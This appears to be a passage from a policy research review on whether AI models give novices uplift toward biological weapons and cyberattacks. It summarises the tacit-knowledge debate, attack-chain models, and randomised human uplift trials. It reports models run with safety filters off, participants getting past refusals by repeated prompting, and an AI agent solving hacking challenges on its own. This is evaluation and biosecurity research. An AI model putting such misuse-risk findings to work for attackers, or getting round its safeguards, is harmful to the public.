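Aum's failure is a standard example in a long-running argument about whether written instructions are enough to build a biological weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that they are not, and her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. An institute there designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

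Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that many analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that an expert could write down. Some of it is unconscious, so the expert doesn't know what to write. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. This knowledge is especially hard to build in a secret programme, because hiding from the police gets in the way of learning. She accepts that AI can help experts solve problems, but thinks a beginner could not tell when the model's advice was wrong, and that even correct advice would not supply the manual skill to follow it.

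As a smaller example, Revill and Jefferson write in a 2014 article, which Righetti cites, that learning to use a pipette properly can take weeks. But they also say that people disagree about how easily individuals could synthesise life.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessors who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may have a false sense of security. Their main human example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. In an earlier version of the paper, they say outright that assessors are wrong to assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

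The examples on the two sides concern different tasks. The Soviet cases show that detailed documents were not enough even for professionals, but those professionals were trying to manufacture military weapons at a factory. A small group with a more modest aim might not need everything that the Stepnogorsk staff lacked. The case of the Norwegian Anders Behring Breivik shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult practical work, but his work was in chemistry, where Danzig also thinks a recipe helps a great deal. Breivik advocated anthrax attacks in his manifesto, yet Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or the ability to produce it. It is unclear whether he tried.

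The efforts to document virus production don't show that a beginner could follow the steps. Aum's lead biologist lacked the relevant practical skill, but the cult also lacked a dangerous organism and ignored its own test results, so nobody can tell how much the missing skill contributed to its failure.

Specialists still disagree widely. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known virus outside her own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. Sceptics of the tacit-knowledge argument told him that many of its case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since then. This is a strong reason not to judge present difficulty by the old cases, but it does not show how much difficulty remains. Watching beginners work is a better way to measure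 that.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The amount of skill an attack demands also determines which attackers are most worrying. In *Who Should We Fear More*, published in 2020, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an attacker must complete. They assume that weak attackers are numerous and powerful ones rare, with power following a power law. An attacker's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If the steps are independent and equally hard, then for a group of similar attackers:

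expected successes = number of attackers × (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

In an invented example, 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong attackers each have an 80% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak attackers | Expected successes, ten strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.4 |
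| 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.6 |

The weak group produces most of the successes when an attack takes one to three steps, and the strong group produces most of them when it takes four or more. Sandberg and Nelson conclude more generally that a successful attacker is likely to be a powerful one when the chain of steps is long, but that weak attackers can quickly overtake strong ones as steps disappear. If AI guaranteed that everyone would succeed at one of four steps, expected successes in this example would rise from 1 to 10 in the weak group and from 4.1 to 5.1 in the strong group.

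Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most. Aum, for example, could pay for buildings and equipment but could not get the biology to work. Bleek's account suggests that it faced several hard steps in a row. If so, help with only one would have changed little.

People who complete a difficult step are probably more able or persistent than average, and so more likely to complete the next one. Multiplying the average success rates for each step treats the steps as independent, so it underestimates the chance that someone will complete a long series of them, particularly in a large and varied group of amateurs.

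### What the record leaves out

Attackers have good reasons to hide what they do, and failures are easy to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's botulinum releases in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its anthrax releases and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, its biological attacks might never have entered any database.

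When failed attempts are missing from the record, attackers look more capable than they are. Suppose 100 groups try to build a weapon and ten succeed. If researchers learn of all ten successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, they will calculate a success rate of 25% when the true rate is 10%. Righetti accepts that the database probably has this bias. He adds that some of the recorded attempts involved closely monitored materials, which may have been harder to acquire than ordinary biological equipment.

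Successful attacks can also stay hidden. Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if people believe the outbreak is natural. No official account of the Rajneeshees' attack appeared until thirteen years later, in 1997.

The database has grown partly because researchers have found older cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events up to 2017, and Tin and colleagues found 565 up to 2020. No year after 2017 had more than ten events, so at least 18 of the 48 additions must have been earlier events. Coverage also depends on how open a country is. About a third of the individuals in the companion database operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to its relatively transparent courts. Of the 24 events recorded for China, 22 came from a single group that the government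 reported in 1998.

With so few cases to learn from, officials and experts have both underestimated and overestimated the threat. Carus says US intelligence officials completely overlooked Aum's rise. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Binder instead finds a general decline in ideologically motivated events since about 2000.

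The record is also old for the kinds of attack that matter most for AI. The database contains no biological attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin, so it provides almost no evidence of what a similar group could do with current laboratory tools, let alone with a current AI model. A success rate from these cases is at most a rough baseline for what past attackers could do without AI.

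The record is better evidence on questions that a few well-documented cases can answer. Aum's failure shows that tens of millions of dollars, several years and a trained virologist do not guarantee a working biological weapon. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, so an incompetent first attack is no reason to dismiss a group. Other attackers switch to something easier. Of the 32 CBRN plots that Binder lists as abandoned, at least twelve led to a plot with conventional weapons. Better biological skills would make such attackers more dangerous only if they then preferred a biological weapon to a bomb.

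Binder thinks abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks, and he recommends more detailed case studies. Interviews with imprisoned or released attackers would add a great deal, though he notes they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. The interviews with Aum's members show how useful this can be. Apparently nobody had previously questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

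## Randomised trials of novices in biology and cybersecurity

Researchers run human uplift studies to measure how much AI helps beginners. Volunteers attempt harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, some with AI and some without. The largest public studies cover laboratory biology, biology problems on a computer, and hacking. AI helped novices greatly with written biology questions but much less with laboratory work or simulated cyberattacks. These studies all used models from 2025, and newer models have already made the cybersecurity results out of date.

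### How a human uplift study works

Researchers first decide who counts as a novice, what the volunteers have to do and what counts as success. They then assign each volunteer at random to a control group, which can use the internet but not AI, or a treatment group, which can use both. If volunteers chose their own group, the ones who picked AI might also be more determined or better with computers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is probably due to AI. Ideally, the people who grade the work don't know which group it came from.

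Some researchers report uplift as an odds ratio instead of a percentage-point difference or a simple ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so if *p* is a group's success rate:

odds ratio = [*p* with AI ÷ (1 − *p* with AI)] ÷ [*p* without AI ÷ (1 − *p* without AI)]

If the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the ratio of the rates is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 3. The two ratios are close when success is rare in both groups.

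The control group's success rate is a finding in its own right because it directly measures how well novices do without AI. This baseline also stays current for longer than the rest of the study. A better model makes the treatment group's result out of date but doesn't affect the baseline, which holds as long as the other tools stay much the same. The baseline is becoming harder to measure, though, because search engines now display AI answers that researchers have to block.

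### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether novices could use AI models to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. One of the trial's senior authors explained in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 did very well on written virology questions but nobody knew whether such a model could help novices in the laboratory in this way.

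The trial's 153 novices were typically bright science students who had barely worked in a laboratory. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and they averaged less than 5 on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the average for the general population.

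The volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which models the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks were not parts of a single project. Volunteers received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

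Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76, and blocked email and messaging for both groups so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Difference in points |
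|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | +4.2 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | −2.8 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | +6.3 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | +3.8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, the ratio is 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

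AI came closest to having a clear effect in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. In the full sample, AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a planned one. It still provides the best single estimate from the trial, and it makes a fivefold gain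 on this kind of task look unlikely for these participants and models.

### What the novices could do without AI

In the dispute over tacit knowledge, the control group's results count against the view that such knowledge always has to come from a teacher. Cell culture involves keeping everything sterile and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half the control group taught themselves cell culture from the internet.

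The other core tasks were much harder for them. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual figures were 18.4% and 11.8%. They describe success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, although their planning figure of 53% was very close to the result. Forecasters also overestimated how many people would complete the core sequence, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

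The successes were concentrated in a few people. Five of the nine people who produced virus also completed cloning, and these five completed the whole core sequence, because nobody could attempt virus production without first passing cell culture. If success at cloning and virus production were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two of the nine to have completed cloning. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier point that multiplying average success rates underestimates how many people will complete a long series of steps.

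The baseline of 5 in 76 has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 14%. It applies to people who had a fully equipped laboratory, supplied materials, a wage and no need for secrecy, and who never had to join the tasks together. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the volunteers could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves.

### Hands or advice

Counting only finished tasks misses much of AI's effect in this trial. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the last one in cloning. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

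One of the main explanations for why this progress didn't lead to more finished work is that the volunteers lacked manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

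The other explanation is that the advice was bad, or that the volunteers didn't know how to get good advice. Two in five AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the people who used AI most were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to make the comparison.

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later reviewed the volunteers' chat transcripts and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), focuses on how volunteers chose starting materials and a method, a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials but only 12 of them succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work.

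But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 were in a position to succeed, and 12 of them (41%) did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice at this stage.

This weakens the case that the trial proves a tacit-knowledge barrier, at least for cloning. Some barrier remains, since more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate may also overstate how well a typical novice would do with a workable plan, because people who identified the right materials despite poor advice were probably more able than the rest.

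### Biology problems on a computer

Most earlier studies with volunteers asked for written work, such as plans or answers to questions, and some had only 8 to 10 participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a larger study, which the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio ran with academic partners. This is a different Zhang from the one behind the attacker matrix. They mention that Anthropic's trials had found notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

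The researchers counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of conducting complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through written and multiple-choice problems over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. This part of the study was not randomised. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on coding problems, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest problem.

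AI raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while the experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

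The comparison with experts needs some caution because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Experts would probably have scored higher with the same time, and might have scored higher still with AI. The results do establish that AI raised these novices' scores far above those of novices without it, which is the comparison that measures uplift.

AI gave no advantage on the longest problem, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, AI's advantage on other problems may come partly from finding the right information quickly. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to interpret.

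The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices using models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this three-way comparison between people, AI, and people with AI. The novices sometimes replaced the models' correct answers with wrong ones, or failed to ask for the right ones.

The novices were also poor judges of their own work. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45% accuracy, compared with roughly 35% for those without AI. AI made them better calibrated but also more confident.

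### Why a large effect and a small one can both be right

The two biology studies used several of the same models at about the same time, so better AI does not explain the difference in their results. The most obvious explanation is that they measured different things. On a written test, a novice can get full marks by copying the model's correct answers. A volunteer in the laboratory has to recognise a good answer, carry out the procedure and often repeat it without a mistake.

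A high baseline success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the control group succeeded at cell culture. Even if every AI user had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8, well short of the gain on the written questions. This limit can't explain the result for the core sequence, where the baseline of 6.6% left plenty of room for improvement.

A novice gets credit for each correct answer on a test, but one wrong choice can ruin a laboratory project. Suppose a project requires three independent decisions and AI raises the chance of getting each one right from 5% to 17%. The chance of getting all three right rises roughly fortyfold, from about 0.01% to 0.5%, but 199 projects in 200 would still fail. People can learn from a failure and try again, as the volunteers did, so errors would do less damage in practice than in this invented example.

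The volunteers also differed. Some of those who answered the written questions had experience evaluating or prompting AI models, and just ten people made nearly 400 attempts at the written problems between them. The laboratory volunteers had four hours of training. Measuring how much this mattered would require a study that gave the same people both kinds of task.

Advice was a weak point across the studies. The laboratory volunteers who chose the wrong materials made that mistake while planning, before they began the lab work. Novices with AI also got most of the written questions wrong. Novices with AI can therefore do much better than other novices and still be too unreliable to finish a long project.

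### RAND's cybersecurity trial

Hacking needs no manual skill, so we might expect AI to help more with it than with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test this on people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026.

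The volunteers were either novices or "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Everyone attempted hacking exercises based on three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. The exercises covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Volunteers had eight hours, and half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

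On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates for whole-chain completion were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence of a larger benefit for novices limited. Chance could easily produce a 13-point difference between the two groups' gains, because each arm of the trial had about 78 people, with fewer in each skill group.

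AI may also have sped up the participants who succeeded. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences were not significant either. Unlike the laboratory volunteers, participants used models that sometimes refused to help. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore tested the models with their safeguards, and may understate how much the same models could help someone without them.

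### Help at the start of a task

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They distinguish it from "execution" uplift, in which AI would help people throughout the attack.

The laboratory trial has a similar pattern. AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but that doesn't show that AI helped at each one. If AI leads more people to start, more will reach every later step even without further help. A better check is to look only at people who reached the intermediate milestone that Hong and colleagues set for each task, and see how many finished.

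| Task | Reached the milestone, internet only | Of those, finished | Reached the milestone, with AI | Of those, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 42 (86%) | 58 | 53 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 14 (78%) | 22 | 12 (55%) |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 5 (71%) | 14 | 8 (57%) |

In all three tasks, more volunteers reached the milestone with AI than without it. Among those who reached it, AI users were slightly more likely to finish cell culture but less likely to finish the other two tasks. This may be because AI helped some weaker volunteers reach the milestone who would otherwise have dropped out earlier, not because it made anyone worse at the later stages. The numbers are also small. Still, the results fit AI helping novices get started much better than they fit AI helping steadily throughout.

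How much this matters for misuse depends on what limits the attacker. If a hard final step stops nearly everyone, helping more people reach it adds few successful attacks at first. But a motivated attacker could keep trying for longer than eight hours or eight weeks, or look for a collaborator who knows how to do the final step. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

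### Low-skilled hackers with AI-written code

RAND's exercises may have been too hard to show how much AI helps the least skilled attackers. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight easier tasks that a "script kiddie" (a low-skilled, opportunistic hacker) might realistically attempt. They divided each task into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

Most studies simulate the attacker instead of recruiting one. In one study, researchers sent ten AI models the requests that an unskilled hacker, or "script kiddie", might make and examined the code they produced. The models rarely refused, and most produced complete, working code. This method is cheaper than a trial with people and easy to repeat for each new model, but it does not show whether a beginner could use the code.

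Che and colleagues recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which compared the tasks one by one, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (confidence interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with AI code would do better than one without it. A 50% chance would mean no effect. Together, the two analyses make a modest benefit likely, and the benefit was again more in making further progress than in completing attacks.

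### Which novices gained most

The four studies set different cut-offs for a novice and gave people very different tasks:

| Study | Volunteers | Task and time | Main result with 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions | Core sequence: 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it. Typical task: ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
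| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Biology problems on a computer, 1.5 to 13 hours each | Accuracy: about 5% without AI, just over 17% with it |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants below expert level | Three attack chains, eight hours | Easiest chain: gain of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants |
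| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Eight simple hacking tasks | 0.88 more steps completed (0.16 to 1.71) |

Several results suggest that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. RAND's novices gained more than its technical participants. In the script-kiddie study, some people completed tasks both with and without AI code. Among them, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of that gain may be chance, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

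A large hacking competition produced a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been more skilled to begin with.

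Other evidence suggests instead that AI helps experts more than novices. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which experts wrote detailed requests and got better results. Novices wrote poor ones, which led to errors and failed tasks, and some kept asking until they got an answer they could use. The researchers add that this gap is not inevitable. In OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

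In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in how much AI helped people with different levels of laboratory experience, familiarity with AI or reasoning scores. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people finished the other tasks. Nearly everyone also had very little laboratory experience, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference between beginners and specialists.

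The trial did show how much novices differ from each other. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture, whereas prior laboratory experience made almost no difference within this inexperienced group. The odds ratio for access to AI was about 1.8, so a novice who scored one standard deviation above average and had no AI did roughly as well as an average novice with AI. Both estimates are uncertain, but a policy that describes its attacker only as a "novice" leaves out reasoning ability, which may matter as much as access to the model.

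These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate tasks that AI can complete from tasks it can only assist with. The least skilled people gain most when AI-generated code works as supplied, because they do not need to be able to write it themselves. Existing skill makes AI more useful when the user has to ask the right question and spot a wrong answer, and the 2025 models still left much of that work to the user.

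### Newer models

RAND's follow-up suggests that the user has much less left to do in hacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself, running on models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

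This test used AI agents, with no volunteers or control group. It didn't measure what share of novices would succeed, but using agents removes most of the reasons novices failed in 2025. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete the challenges. Tasks like these are close to the simple case in which the result depends only on the better of the user and the model.

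The challenges did not include defenders, who might notice an intrusion and respond. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including them in future tests, although this would cost more and make the results depend on the defenders' skill. An attacker's own ability may still matter against a well-defended target, even if it no longer matters much against an unpatched, unmonitored computer.

In biology, the reanalysis of the laboratory trial gives some indication of what newer models might change. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written questions. In November 2026 they still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

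Their figures allow a rough calculation for the cloning task. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. If better advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The completion rate would then have been 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose badly in 2025 may also have been less skilled with their hands.

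## How far volunteers can stand in for attackers

The volunteers in these trials were law-abiding people doing harmless tasks for pay. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials about what makes the results hard to interpret. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they depend on students, professionals or specialists whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

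The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 trials, seven of which examined worst-case misuse. Ten of the interviewees had worked on just one trial, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Their views therefore reflect early experience, mostly outside the companies that use the results.

### Choosing and preparing the volunteers

Paskov and colleagues list three remedies for volunteers who don't resemble the people of interest, but none works well for attackers. The first is a natural experiment, in which a company releases a model to some users before others and researchers compare the two groups. This could work for programmers, whose output researchers can observe, but attackers hide theirs. The second is to use AI agents as trial participants. They can expose a badly designed task cheaply, but they may not behave as people would. The third is to adjust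 the results statistically, for example by giving more weight to volunteers who resemble attackers. That requires knowing what attackers are like, and the largest database of past attackers records the education of only about a quarter of them.

For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights gave 527 non-experts a one-page profile of an invented attacker, with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a budget. The volunteers then wrote an attack plan in the first person, as that attacker. In the biological scenario, the attacker worked alone with $7,500. A profile like this can stop volunteers from proposing things the attacker couldn't afford, but it can't give them the attacker's persistence. The main session lasted six hours, and the graders had to allow for a real attacker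 possibly having weeks or months.

Nobody carried out the plans, so specialists estimated how likely each was to work. For the biological plans written with AI, scientists put the average chance of releasing the agent as intended at 7%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 25%. Because the two groups disagreed so widely, their estimates are a poor substitute for watching people attempt a task.

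Volunteers also differ in their skill with AI. The interviewee from an AI company thought that someone who had never used it would gain little at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports this. In its trial with 673 German IT apprentices, AI generally helped those with above-median knowledge of AI the most. AI also raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond the apprentices' training, so people don't need to be experts in a field to benefit.

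Researchers can test volunteers' AI skills before admitting them, balance those skills between the groups, train everyone, or adjust for differences afterwards. The right choice depends on the purpose of the trial. One of Paskov's interviewees distinguished between how well people use AI for a task today and how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people could eventually use it, especially if it can't withdraw the model later, but a trial that gives beginners a few hours of training mostly measures how well they use it now.

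### Control groups, tasks and changing models

The tools available to the control group determine what a trial measures. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people wrote a plan with the company's Beam model and ten with another AI model, Kimi K3. The trial therefore measured marginal risk over an existing model rather than uplift over ordinary tools. It couldn't provide much evidence either way, because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on standard control groups for common settings and state which existing tools people could use instead of the model.

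Keeping the control group away from AI is also difficult. Volunteers can open a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Researchers can lend restricted laptops, block websites and let participants admit to cheating without penalty. Hong and colleagues took the first two steps in the Active Site laboratory trial, and four of the 76 people in their control group later reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Larger rewards would make volunteers more like determined attackers, but would also give the control group more reason to cheat.

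A trial can cover only a few of the possible routes to an attack, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on another. The interviewees suggested a shared library of tasks, which would let researchers cover more routes without all having to design their own tasks.

Researchers would still need to know how well a harmless task predicts performance on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring pairs of tasks for similarity, on features such as the expertise and materials required, and then checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Both tasks in each pair have to be harmless, so applying the results to a weapon means assuming that the relationship also holds for dangerous tasks. The suggested standard is also low, since their detailed protocol requires a correlation of only 0.25, at which one task may explain only about 6% of the variation in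 uplift on the other. In their worked example, a pair with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of meeting that standard, but the numbers are illustrative, and the same formula would give a pair with no similarity a 68% chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the Active Site trial. Most thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct a dangerous virus, which offers some support for the choice of tasks. But the virologists, who presumably knew the work best, predicted the trial's results least accurately. They expected 30% of the control group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did, so their opinion about what the tasks predict is weak evidence.

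The model can also change during a trial. In Active Site's 39-day study, the AI group received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but it no longer measured the effect of a fixed set of models. Paskov and colleagues suggest that companies guarantee researchers access to a fixed version. This would make the results easier to interpret, but they would apply to an older model.

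Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in the METR post that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests are still a good guide. Between trials, a company would accept the risk that a released model's safeguards were too weak, and it would tighten them if the next trial's results were bad. Righetti acknowledges that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards, which rules out models that anyone can download.

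Money is a smaller obstacle to running such a trial than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of automated biology tests. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such trials. This one took four people more than a year.

### The trial compared with a real attempt

The conditions in the Active Site trial differed from those of a real attempt in ways that push the results in opposite directions:

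| Condition | In the trial | In a real attempt | Likely error in predicting an attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and materials | Supplied | The attacker must obtain them | Too high |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary | Necessary at every stage | Too high |
| Tasks | Separate, some of them simplified | One continuous project with extra stages | Too high |
| Safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests | Off | On for most leading models | Too high with AI |
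| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Possibly months or years | Too low |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus | Sometimes extreme determination | Too low |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training | As much as the attacker wants | Too low with AI |
| Outside help | No messages, forum posts or home study | Collaborators, courses and forums | Too low |
| AI models | Mid-2025 | The latest available | Too low with AI |

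The sizes of these errors are mostly unknown. For example, switching off the safety classifiers may have made little difference in 2025. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on in their study of computer-based biology problems, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. But safeguards on the newest models may be harder to get around.

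A condition that affects both groups can also change how much AI helps. Secrecy makes success harder with or without AI, but an attacker who can't safely consult a colleague may find a chatbot especially useful. If so, the trial could overstate an attacker's chance of success and understate the uplift from AI.

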